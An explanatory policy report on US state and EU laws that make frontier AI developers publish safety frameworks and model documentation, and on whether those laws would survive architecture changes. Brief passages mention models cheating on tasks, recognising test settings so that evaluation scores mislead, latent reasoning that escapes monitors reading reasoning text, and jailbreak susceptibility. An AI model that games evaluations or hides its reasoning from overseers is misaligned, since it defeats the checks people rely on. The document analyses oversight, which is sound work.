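# Laws that make AI developers publish safety frameworks and model documentation, and whether they would survive a change of AI architecture

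## What the laws require and what an architecture change would be

Since 2025, California, the European Union, New York and Illinois have adopted rules that require developers of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models to write a safety framework, which is their policy for identifying, assessing and reducing severe risks. Developers must also document the models they release and report on the dangers they looked for in them. They publish some of these documents on their websites and send others to a regulator.

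Lawmakers wrote these rules while large language models dominated the field, and supporters expect the rules to outlast those models. In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, argues that mandated transparency suits a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. It is unclear how much of the content of the required documents depends on features of language models and would become irrelevant or empty if developers moved to a different kind of system.

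### Large language models and training compute

A large language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function. It takes in text and computes a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. To write an answer, software picks a likely token, adds it to the text and runs the function again, often thousands of times. The probabilities depend on the function's weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

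In initial training, the network predicts each next token in a huge body of text. An algorithm compares each prediction with the token that followed and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more probable. The network learns French and chemistry through this process, without anyone programming them in. The developer then post-trains the model by training it further on examples of good answers (fine-tuning) and rewarding successful attempts at set tasks (reinforcement learning). The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after the initial training.

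The developer then freezes the weights, tests the model for dangerous abilities and releases it, usually as an online service and sometimes as a set of weights that anyone can download. The release normally comes with a system card or model card, a document that describes the tests. The laws depend on this sequence, in which a finished model has a release date and somebody can examine it before the public gets it.

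Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. For ordinary language models a rule of thumb gives a good estimate:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is training compute, N is the number of weights that process each token, and D is the number of tokens in the training data. The six is the approximate number of operations each weight takes part in for each token. About two of these (a multiplication and an addition) happen when the network makes its prediction, and about four more when the algorithm works out how to adjust the weight. A model with a trillion weights and 17 trillion training tokens therefore needs about 10^26 operations, the level above which the three American state laws apply. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would take about 3,200 years to perform them. A hundred thousand such chips would take about twelve days at full speed, and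 longer in practice.

The figure is a total number of operations, not a speed. *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a detailed comparison of these laws from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), mistakenly describes the legal threshold as operations "per second", which is the unit for a chip's speed. Lawmakers like training compute because a company can estimate it before training begins, and because language models trained with more of it have generally been more capable. But it only measures what went into a model, which doesn't establish whether the model is dangerous.

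### From company policies to statutes

AI companies began publishing safety frameworks before laws required them. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December. Both set capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which the company promised stronger safeguards. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, leading AI companies signed a similar voluntary pledge, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. CSIS counts 20 signatories and places the pledge among the lightest of the nine regimes it compares. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025.

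California's legislature first passed a stricter bill, Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, which would have required developers to build in a way to shut a model down completely, have safety protocols in place before training started, and pay for yearly independent audits. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 and commissioned an expert report, which came out in June 2025 and stressed transparency. Wiener's second bill, SB 53, became law on 29 September 2025 without those provisions. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the new act also caps fines at $1 million per violation, where SB 1047 would have allowed up to 30% of a model's compute cost, and gives developers 15 days instead of 72 hours to report safety incidents.

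The remaining duties in SB 53 made an existing industry custom mandatory, as the legislature acknowledged. In its findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the legislature credits the major developers with having already made published frameworks an industry best practice, and complains only that not every developer reports consistently or fully enough. CSIS sees the same pattern across the country, where the most demanding bills failed and the ones that mirrored industry practice passed.

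The amended version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) follows SB 53 almost word for word. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden the release of models that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", and it covered developers based on their spending on compute. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on changes with the legislature. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill's broad duties lacked "adequate specificity". The amendment, which she signed on 27 March 2026 according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), repealed the original article and replaced it with the current text.

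Illinois became the third state with such a law when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026 (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The act copies the core of California's law and restores the yearly independent audit that California had dropped. New York and Illinois have also both restored the 72-hour deadline for incident reports.

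The EU AI Act of 2024 sets out, in broad terms, the duties of providers of general-purpose AI models. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the EU Code), drafted by independent experts and published on 10 July 2025, details one way to meet those duties. Signing is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must show by other means that it complies with the Act. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta is not listed.

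Whether the state laws last depends partly on the federal government. The main attempts to override them so far have been an executive order, a White House legislative framework and a proposed agency statement, none of which is a statute, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The leading bill in the House of Representatives, the FRONTIER Act, dates from July 2026 and uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations. The original version would have barred states from adding their own duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. An outline of 19 November, described in Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), would instead let stricter state laws stand. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites Politico as reporting that the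 rewritten bill would also require disclosures and audits where AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. The rewritten bill was still a draft at the start of December 2026.

### The mandates side by side

The three state laws use the same two tiers. A "frontier developer" has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations. A "large frontier developer" also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, and has most of the duties.

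| | In force | Who must act | Documents for the public | Documents for a regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **SB 53** (California) | 1 January 2026 | Frontier developers for transparency reports; large frontier developers for frameworks and risk assessments | Safety framework; transparency report with each new or substantially modified model | Summaries of risks from the company's internal use of its models, every three months unless it sets another reasonable schedule; incident reports |
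| **EU AI Act with the EU Code** | 2 August 2025 for new models; enforcement from 2 August 2026; older models by 2 August 2027 | Providers of general-purpose models for documentation; providers of models with "systemic risk" for safety duties | Summary of training content; summaries of the safety framework and Model Report where needed to reduce risk | Full safety framework; Model Report before release; technical documentation on request; serious-incident reports |
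| **RAISE Act as amended** (New York) | 1 January 2027 | As in California, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | As in California | As in California, plus a disclosure statement on ownership and contacts, renewed at least every two years |
| **SB 315** (Illinois) | 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 | As in California | As in California, plus a summary and a redacted copy of the yearly audit report | As in California, plus a disclosure statement |

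The table's New York entries follow the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. Its Illinois entries follow the Senate-passed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, and the enacted version confirms the 2028 date for frameworks. The European dates come from artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

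Law firms disagree about when Illinois's transparency reporting requirement takes effect. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* (2026), written before the governor signed the bill, puts transparency reporting in 2028 along with audits. Wilson Sonsini applies the 2028 date only to the framework and the audit, as does Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The Senate text favours the second reading, since it attaches the 2028 date to the framework and the audit and gives no date for the transparency report. The difference matters little in practice, because California already requires the same report from the same companies.

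That overlap matters more than the differences in dates. Davis Wright Tremaine describes the three state laws as a de facto national standard, since developers of advanced models will operate in all three states. This is convenient for companies, but it also means that the laws share the same gaps. A new kind of system that falls outside California's definition of a frontier model would also fall outside the definitions in New York and Illinois.

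The EU Code differs from SB 53 mainly in who reads the documents. SB 53 makes the main documents public, with redactions for trade secrets and security, and the state also receives more limited confidential reports on internal use and incidents. Under the EU Code, companies send the most complete documents to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models. The Office receives the safety framework unredacted within five business days of its completion, while the public sees only summaries, and only where publication helps reduce risk. This difference would matter if the technology became unfamiliar, because EU officials who can't understand a Model Report can ask the company for more information, and since August 2026 they have had the power to enforce such requests. Under SB 53, members of the public can send questions about a transparency report through a contact channel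 the law requires, but they have no right to an answer.

### Four test cases

An architecture change is a change in how developers build or train the leading AI systems that is large enough to invalidate assumptions based on today's large language models. Making a language model bigger or enabling it to handle pictures does not qualify. A system that uses a familiar network can still qualify if its developer trains or runs it in a way that lawmakers did not anticipate. Researchers are actively working on four such changes, which are at very different stages of maturity.

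**Less training compute.** Suppose a company trains a model with 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the American threshold, and the model can still find and exploit flaws in the software that runs a power grid. Better training methods could make this possible by producing more ability per operation. Distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, already does this. A company could also use its compute when the model runs, letting it work through long chains of intermediate steps before it answers. Bengio and colleagues call this inference-time scaling and report particularly large gains from it on complex problems in mathematics, software engineering and science. They also find that extra compute in the initial training still improves models, so training compute remains a useful but less reliable measure of ability. This change is the furthest along of the four,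 and parts of it are already ordinary commercial practice.

**Learning after release.** A language model normally stops learning when its developer freezes the weights. A chatbot that seems to remember its user is generally working from saved notes, which software inserts into the text it processes. A system capable of what researchers call continual learning would keep changing its own weights while in use. Two hospitals might lease the same assistant, let it update itself every night on the day's cases, and find after six months that they were running two different models, neither of which the developer had tested. SEAL, a 2025 project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had a language model generate its own training material and then used that material to update the model's weights. Google researchers have proposed a design called Titans, in which a memory module keeps adjusting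 its weights while the model is in use. The main technical obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which networks tend to lose old skills as they acquire new ones. The SEAL team also ran into this problem.

**A system not built on language.** An example would be an agent that runs a chemical plant and could learn to run a quite different one. It would take in sensor readings and put out valve settings. Evaluators can test a chatbot by typing in a question about nerve agents and judging the reply. They could not test this system that way, although it might be very good at helping to make a nerve agent. One way to build such a system is reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a numerical reward. It can be used alone or with a world model, a learned simulator that predicts what will happen after each possible action. Dreamer, a programme led by Danijar Hafner at Google DeepMind,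 combines the two and learned to collect diamonds in Minecraft without human demonstrations. Meta's V-JEPA 2 learned to predict events from video and, after a little training on robot footage, could plan the movements of a robot arm. Neither can do nearly as wide a range of tasks as a language model (Dreamer trains a new agent for each task), so a general agent of this kind is still hypothetical.

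**Reasoning that humans cannot read.** Current reasoning models produce their intermediate steps as text, which safety staff can search for signs that a model is cheating on a task or has noticed that it is being tested. The text is useful evidence, though it does not always reflect what drives the answer. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish test settings from real use, which makes a good test score harder to trust by itself. A model could instead do its intermediate work in long lists of numbers that never become words. Coconut, a method that researchers at Meta described in December 2024, feeds the network's internal state back in as its next input instead of converting it into a token. In experiments with a small model, the method improved results on certain logic problems. If it worked at scale, customers might see the same kind of answers in the same chat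 window, but the people who check the model would lose the text they now search.

Real systems could combine these changes. An agent that plans inside a world model would probably also reason in a form that nobody can read, and it might well keep learning after deployment. The cases are still worth separating because each challenges a different assumption: that training compute indicates how dangerous a model is, that the model stays the same after release, that evaluators can question it in words, and that its reasoning can be inspected. A rule may depend on only one of these assumptions.

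### What a robust rule has to do

To survive an architecture change, a rule must still apply, and readers must still be able to learn something useful about the risk from the resulting document. The rule still applies if it covers the company and the system and some event triggers the duty it imposes.

A rule can pass either test and fail the other. SB 53 requires every transparency report to list the languages a model supports. The developer of the chemical-plant agent could comply fully by writing "none", and readers would learn nothing useful. The reverse happens with the cheap model that can attack a power grid. An account of how its developer tests for hacking ability would be useful, but the developer has no duty to publish one because the model was trained with only 10^24 operations.

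The demand for useful information comes from the statutes. California's legislature wrote that mandatory reporting should give government and the public "timely and accurate information", and New York's findings repeat the phrase. A workable and checkable definition of "useful" is that the document could change a decision. After reading it, an official might open an inquiry, a customer might decide not to install the system, or an outside researcher might know which claim to test first. A document that would read the same whether the system was safe or dangerous is not useful, even if it is complete.

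It is easier to notice that a rule has stopped applying than that it has stopped producing useful information. In the first case an expected document does not appear, and journalists or rival companies may ask why. In the second, the company still produces the document on time with every heading filled in, and a regulator that checks only for completeness will record compliance. Identifying the second failure therefore takes a closer reading of what each law requires a company to write. The rules that pass both tests form a paradigm-robust floor, the minimum set that would still apply and still yield useful information after any of the four changes.

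## Why these laws regulate process instead of technology

One reason to expect these laws to outlast language models is that they leave the technical detail to developers, who know more about their models than regulators do. A developer has trained the model, run tests that nobody outside the company has seen, and found out where the model fails. To write a detailed safety rule, officials would need that information from the company, which may be building its models differently by the time the rule takes effect. SB 53 instead requires large frontier developers to write, publish and follow their own safety frameworks. Because the statute does not specify safeguards, legislators do not have to amend it each time the right ones change.

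Governments tried this kind of rule on food processors and chemical plants long before they tried it on AI companies, and researchers have measured some of the results.

### Regulating the plan

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) sorts rules by the stage of a firm's work at which government intervenes. Technology-based regulation prescribes equipment or methods. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), an expert report commissioned by Governor Newsom, gives the example of the state building code's 7.5-inch limit on the height of a stair. Performance-based regulation sets a result and lets the firm decide how to achieve it, as when a rule caps workers' exposure to a hazardous chemical. Management-based regulation applies earlier, while the firm is planning, and requires it to work out what could go wrong, choose its own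 controls and check that they work.

The food-safety system called Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points (HACCP) is management-based. American meat inspectors traditionally looked at and smelled carcasses, which does not reveal bacteria. In 1996 the Department of Agriculture issued rules requiring meat and poultry plants to list the hazards at every stage of production and identify the points where the plant can control them. For each point, the plant sets a limit, such as a minimum temperature for a sausage factory's oven, decides how often to check it, and writes down what it will do when a reading falls outside the limit. The plant keeps records for inspectors, but it chooses its own control points and limits.

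Whether a rule still applies after the technology changes depends on its type. A technology-based rule that required developers to scan a model's written reasoning for signs of deception would have nothing to apply to if the model reasoned in lists of numbers. A performance-based rule that required a model to refuse 99% of a fixed set of questions about nerve agents would be meaningless for an agent that runs a chemical plant and doesn't answer questions. A process-based rule that required developers to find out how their systems could cause mass casualties, and to write down what they will do about it, would still make sense in both cases.

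Coglianese and Lazer favour performance standards where government can measure the harm cheaply, because firms can then look for the least costly way to meet them. A technology standard can work well where firms use similar methods that stay the same for years. The theoretical case for management-based rules is strongest where government can neither measure the harm nor rely on firms being alike. Chemical accidents fit this description because no laboratory test shows how safely a plant handles its chemicals, and the federal process-safety standard covers more than 25,000 very different facilities.

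The risks of frontier AI are also hard to measure, since disasters are rare and tests give only weak evidence of how likely they are. But most of the leading developers currently train large language models through roughly the same steps. Their methods are a poor target for detailed rules mainly because those methods may change. The argument for process rules in this field therefore depends heavily on expecting technical change, and a legislature that was sure language models would last could write much more specific rules.

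Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, make the broader case for regulating process across AI as a whole. To write fixed rules, which they call guardrails, a regulator has to know in advance what path the technology will take. If a rule banned the use of race as a variable, for example, a model might still discriminate through postcodes, which correlate with race, and the ban could stop the developer from checking whether it did. They call their alternative a leash because it lets companies explore under supervision. A company would document what its system is for and how it could fail, test it, act on the results and repeat the process.

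They would keep fixed rules for problems that people already understand well. A regulator could test an AI-assisted car brake like any other brake, or require chatbots to give a crisis line number to anyone who asks about self-harm. Much of their argument concerns the variety of AI's uses, from cancer screening to film recommendations. That variety matters less for laws that cover a few general-purpose models and a short list of catastrophes. For those laws, the pace of change is a better reason to regulate process.

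Legislators who choose this approach still have to decide how specific to be. Massachusetts makes factories plan how to use fewer toxic chemicals, but its rules require only a "good faith and reasonable effort" to find ways of doing so. The federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) lists eight subjects that a chemical plant's operating instructions must cover, including initial start-up and emergency shutdown. Coglianese and Lazer warn that inspectors struggle to enforce a vague requirement fairly, and that a detailed one removes the flexibility that justified the approach.

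Detailed requirements may no longer fit if AI architecture changes. The EPA's list suits chemical plants because they start up and shut down, just as SB 53's requirement to list supported languages suits chatbots. As a compromise, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) pairs a general binding rule with detailed guidance. A food processor may depart from the guidance if it can show that its own method is equally safe. The EU's arrangement is somewhat similar, with broad duties in the AI Act and the detail in a voluntary code. Officials can revise guidance without returning to the legislature, although Coglianese and Lazer note that firms may come to treat it as binding.

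### "Trust but verify"

Bommasani and colleagues call their approach "trust but verify". They argue that policy should draw on developers' expertise, because developers know the most about their models, but that outsiders need to be able to check what developers claim. Their report supports this principle with historical cases in which companies knew about a danger and the public did not. It does not endorse any particular bill.

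In 1954 cigarette manufacturers paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty about whether smoking was harmful, while research they funded privately confirmed that it was. According to the report, ExxonMobil's researchers projected global warming with 63% to 83% accuracy, while the company publicly called such projections speculative. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that governments should require companies to share their risk research early and should arrange for independent experts to examine it. They find AI companies similarly opaque. On the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores major developers on what they disclose, the average scores were 34% for training data, 31% for risk mitigations and 15% for the models' effects after release.

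They do not expect publication to be enough. They call transparency "an instrumental, rather than terminal, goal for policy", and they also want legal protection for whistleblowers and outside researchers, and a system for reporting harm after release. But their historical cases fit only part of the AI problem. The tobacco and oil companies already knew about the danger and concealed it, whereas an AI developer may not have discovered what its model can do, in which case a disclosure law would not reveal the danger.

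*Trust but Verify* (2026), a guide to implementing SB 53 by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, adds that policymakers face an "evidence dilemma". If they act too early, they may entrench bad rules, and if they wait, they may leave the public exposed to serious risks. SB 53 could ease the dilemma by producing evidence. Companies choose their own risk practices and disclose their reasons, government bodies check the claims, and legislators use the results to write better rules later. The guide treats SB 53 as a step toward those rules. It leaves open how much evidence the law will produce, which depends on choices such as which companies it covers and how detailed their frameworks must be.

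Several contributors have since taken jobs with organisations that the law affects. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who also co-led the 2025 report, is now at Anthropic. Dean Ball, an adviser to the project, is at OpenAI, and Michael Chen is at the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives companies' confidential reports under SB 53. All three finished their work on the guide before they moved. They know the subject well, but they are also close to the policy whose promise they are judging.

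The claim about evidence is plausible, but some of the evidence would be much less useful after an architecture change. Five years of chatbot test results would be little help to a legislator deciding how to regulate the chemical-plant agent. A record of which companies kept their commitments, and which ones found problems only after release, would still be useful, as would officials' experience of requesting information and judging the answers.

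John Bailey of AEI makes a more modest case. He calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" and says that it holds developers to their safety commitments. On this view, the law mainly turns a promise that a company could abandon into a duty. That benefit does not depend on the architecture, as long as the company's promises cover its new systems. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* argues that SB 53 also levels the playing field between companies by writing existing practice into law. CSIS finds a consensus forming around published safety frameworks, with further bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

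### Compliance on paper

A law that lets companies design their own compliance also lets them influence what counts as compliance. For example, American civil rights law banned employment discrimination but did not spell out what employers had to do to comply. In *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992), the sociologist Lauren Edelman described how employers responded with equal-opportunity offices, written policies and other visible signs of compliance, which did not necessarily change whom they hired or promoted. In later work, she found that judges increasingly accepted such measures as evidence of fair treatment.

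Statutes now require safety frameworks, which began as a company custom. Courts could eventually treat a well-organised framework as proof of adequate care, although no judge has yet had to decide what an adequate framework contains.

American law often treats a company more leniently if it has a compliance programme. In *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003), the law professor Kimberly Krawiec found little evidence that these programmes deter misconduct. She argued that many may be for show, adopted because they reduce companies' liability and reassure the public.

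Coglianese and Lazer agree that firms may treat planning as a paper exercise, and they use a simple model to explain the incentives. Planning costs a firm C, and carrying out the plan brings it a net gain M, which may be negative. The firm learns M only by planning, so it has to decide whether to plan based on the expected value, E(M). Without regulation, it will plan if E(M) > C, and it will carry out the plan if M > 0.

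Suppose there is a 10% chance that planning will reveal a way to save $1 million, and otherwise it will reveal nothing worth doing. E(M) is then $100,000, and the firm will plan if that costs less than $100,000. Now add a 10% chance that planning will reveal a measure that benefits only the public, and that the regulator will force the firm to spend $2 million on it. The expected gain becomes:

E(M) = 0.1 × $1,000,000 − 0.1 × $2,000,000 = −$100,000

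The firm now does better by not looking for problems. Coglianese and Lazer conclude that government usually has to enforce both the planning and the follow-through, with expected penalties large enough to change the firm's decision.

An AI developer faces a similar calculation when it decides how hard to search for dangerous abilities, because a thorough test may oblige it to delay a release. SB 53 requires a developer to write a plan and follow it, but caps each fine at $1 million. Even a company at the law's $500 million annual revenue threshold takes in more than that in a day, about $1.4 million. Lawsuits and bad publicity could cost far more, so they may matter more than the fines.

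Under this approach, firms write their own plans because they know about hazards that an inspector would miss. Coglianese and Lazer point out that a firm can often leave these same hazards out of its plan without anyone noticing.

Publishing the plan might help if outsiders read it and react, but the law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider doubt that this happens often. Their paper *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2011) argues that disclosure rules have largely failed in many fields, including consumer credit and medical consent, because people ignore the documents, cannot understand them, or do not know how to use them in a decision. Legislators keep choosing disclosure anyway, because it costs the state little and meets few objections. Disclosures can also be weakly worded. The California report describes the first cigarette warning in the United States, a single line on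 packets from 1966 saying that smoking "may be hazardous". Cigarette companies had lobbied for this wording over stronger alternatives.

This criticism mainly concerns ordinary people making unfamiliar choices. Few customers will read a safety framework, but the laws do not depend on them. Rival companies, journalists, academics and officials can read the documents, and one careful reader can alert the rest. Disclosure may also affect the company itself, because managers have to gather information before they can report it. For this reason, Coglianese and Lazer treat a reporting rule as a basic form of management-based regulation if its purpose is to make managers pay attention to a harm. After an architecture change, however, fewer outside experts could judge what a company had written, and the documents would be more like the ones that Ben-Shahar and Schneider describe.

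### Results from pollution and food safety

Some of the best evidence comes from pollution prevention. Fourteen American states adopted laws that required factories to review their use of toxic chemicals and set goals and procedures for reducing the risk. *Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear 2007) compared plants in states that had such laws with plants in states that did not, so that a nationwide fall in pollution would not be mistaken for an effect of the laws. Coglianese and Crum cite Bennear as evidence that the laws reduced toxic air pollution.

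States choose their own laws, so the states that adopted planning laws may have differed from the rest in other ways. An early effect also might not last, since a factory will probably make the cheapest improvements in its first round of planning.

*The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* examines state prevention programmes together with the federal Pollution Prevention Act of 1990. Using differences in when states adopted their programmes and what those programmes contained, it finds strong evidence that they can affect factories' toxic releases. The working-paper version adds that when regulators monitor pollution more closely, reported releases may go down or up, depending on whether regulators can verify the figures. A factory might pollute less, or it might stop understating its releases. AI incident reports would be similarly ambiguous, since a rise in their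 number under SB 53 could mean that models had become more dangerous or that companies had become more honest.

A Massachusetts law requires firms to write a plan and have a state-authorised specialist certify it, but doesn't require them to carry it out. In a survey that Coglianese and Lazer cite, about 80% of facilities reported carrying out at least some of the projects they had identified. These results are self-reported, and "some" could mean very little. But the plans were confidential, so public pressure cannot explain the result. The survey supports the idea that making managers study a problem can change what a firm does, even when the law doesn't force it to act.

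The food-safety evidence is more mixed. Coglianese and Crum cite Minor and Parrett's 2017 study of the FDA's juice rule as evidence that foodborne illness fell after HACCP planning became compulsory. But three years after the seafood rule took effect, most fish processors still had plans that did not comply. FDA inspectors visited once a year and usually examined a single product line. During about half of those visits the line was not running, so they could review only the paperwork.

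The Department of Agriculture had inspectors at every meat and poultry plant, but they lacked the training to judge whether a plant's plan was any good. They could judge only whether the plant followed it. Officials in the two largest inspection offices estimated that reviewing all the plans could take up to five more years. Coglianese and Lazer saw a risk that plants would either keep old plans for years while waiting for a review, or operate under new ones that no regulator had examined. A similar delay would be serious in AI, where a company may release several generations of models in that time.

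In *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, Coglianese and Nash think management-based strategies deserve more attention because they can produce good results, but doubt that the results will be large or reliable enough for society to make these strategies its main form of environmental protection.

### How far frontier AI resembles these industries

Pollution planning worked partly because it could serve a factory's own interests. Toxic chemicals cost money, and a factory that had to study how it used them could find ways to buy less. AI developers also benefit from some safety work. Customers dislike unreliable products, and no company wants its model's weights stolen. A developer gains much less from stopping a stranger who wants help with a pathogen, since most of the harm would fall on other people. Coglianese and Lazer's model predicts that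 companies will need outside pressure both to plan for this kind of risk and to follow through on their plans.

Regulators in the older fields also had outcomes they could count, such as pounds of chemicals and cases of food poisoning. The Department of Agriculture supplemented HACCP with performance standards for *E. coli* and *Salmonella*, so a plant with an excellent plan could still fail if its meat was contaminated. A federal appeals court held in 2001 that the *Salmonella* standards exceeded the department's authority. AI catastrophes are too rare for anyone to compare their number before and after SB 53. The available substitutes are test results and reports of smaller incidents, and much of that information comes from the companies.

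The small number of frontier AI companies is a clear advantage for oversight. A small team of experts could study every company's safety framework closely, which no agency could do for 25,000 chemical facilities, and could review a changed plan within weeks. The EU and Illinois make more use of this advantage than California does, because they provide for closer outside review.

Food companies could also draw on established science. They knew that *Salmonella* was a hazard and how to kill it. AI developers understand their models less well, because training produces abilities that nobody programmed and that testers sometimes discover late. Coglianese and Crum consider this a reason to use management-based rules, since these make a company define and look for harms that nobody has yet specified. But the quality of the company's plan still depends on how much it knows.

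After a change of architecture, a developer would know less about its own system, and perhaps much less than it knows about today's language models. It would probably still know more than any regulator. Its first safety plan for an assistant that keeps learning after release would contain more guesses than its tenth plan for a chatbot. The duty to plan would still make the developer look for hazards, but the developer would have less experience to guide the search, and officials would have few earlier plans to compare with the new one.

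## Which developers and models are covered

Only companies that fall within a law's definitions have to write a safety plan. The duties let developers choose their technology, but lawmakers had to describe that technology to define which models are covered. Many of the technical assumptions in SB 53 and the EU AI Act are therefore in the definitions, and a change of architecture could take a company outside the law.

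### The American definitions

SB 53 narrows its scope through three definitions. An "artificial intelligence model" is a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments. Software that sets the valves in a chemical plant would qualify. In the text that AGORA reproduces, a "foundation model" must also be "trained on a broad data set", "designed for generality of output" and "adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks". A frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations.

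That total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer, so a company can't stay below the threshold by stopping its initial training early and doing the rest as reinforcement learning. A company also becomes a frontier developer when it starts a training run intended to use that much compute, so the duties can begin before the model exists.

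The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee added the revenue test later in the drafting, in July 2025, with a threshold of $100 million a year to avoid overburdening startups. By September the revenue threshold was $500 million, and the committee described lighter duties for developers that met only the compute threshold.

Those smaller developers must publish basic facts about each model, report critical safety incidents, avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk and respect the act's whistleblower protections. They don't have to write a safety framework, summarise their risk assessments or tell the state about risks from internal use. They also can't be fined under the act's penalty clause, which applies only to a "large frontier developer". The act counts revenue from the previous calendar year, so a company that earned nothing in 2026 and $3 billion in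 2027 would first have to publish a safety framework in January 2028.

New York and Illinois share these thresholds and differ mainly in the duties they impose. According to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*, the three laws reach any developer whose models are accessible to users in those states. Only a few models exceed 10^26 operations today, but the article cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

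### The European definitions

The lower of the EU AI Act's two levels covers any general-purpose AI model, which the Act defines as a model that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The definition doesn't mention language, and it mentions large-scale training on data without human labels only as an example.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give companies an "indicative criterion" that they can check more easily. A model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can either generate language or produce images or video from text. The Commission chose these outputs because models use language to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and it believes no other kind of output gives a model such a wide range of abilities.

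The guidelines allow exceptions to the criterion. A speech-transcription model trained with 10^24 operations meets it because it produces text, but is not general-purpose because it does only one job. A model that fails the criterion is still general-purpose if it can do a wide range of tasks. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) notes that "significant generality" is still undefined, and suggests that the vagueness is deliberate, to leave room for technical change.

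The upper level covers general-purpose models with systemic risk, whose providers owe the safety duties. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. The provider may argue that the model is less capable than its compute suggests. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. Neither level has a revenue test. The EU's July 2026 amendments postponed many other duties but left the general-purpose rules on schedule, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

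### Dangerous models trained with less compute

A model that could attack a power grid after only 10^24 operations of training would fall outside all three American laws. This holds even if OpenAI or Google built it, because a large developer's safety framework has to cover only its frontier models. Developers are "encouraged", but not required, to report incidents involving smaller models. The whistleblower chapter covers more models, because it protects certain safety staff at a frontier developer when they report catastrophic risks from any of its foundation models.

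Existing models already show how far below the threshold a strong system can be. DeepSeek's technical report on its V3 model, released in December 2024, gives 37 billion active weights per token and 14.8 trillion training tokens. The usual formula puts the initial training at:

6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24

That is a thirtieth of the American threshold and a third of the European one. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) noted that DeepSeek's later models were also below California's threshold, although the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation had found them far easier to hijack and jailbreak (get to ignore their safety training) than comparable models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Weak safeguards don't by themselves make a model capable of catastrophe, but these tests show that compute doesn't indicate how well a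 developer has protected its model.

A fixed threshold becomes outdated in two ways. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that the compute used for frontier training has doubled about every six months. At that rate, a threshold equal to the compute of the largest training run would be a sixteenth of the largest run's compute two years later, and the law would cover many models that were no longer exceptional. Better methods also reduce the compute needed for any given ability. If they halved it every year, an ability that now takes 10^27 operations would drop below the American threshold in about three years and four months. Raising the threshold would address the first problem but worsen the second.

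California's legislature acknowledged this gap, writing in its findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation. New York's legislature tried to close part of the gap in its original 2025 bill. The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* describes a provision in that bill that would have covered smaller models if they cost at least $5 million to build. The provision was meant for distilled models, and the amended act omits it.

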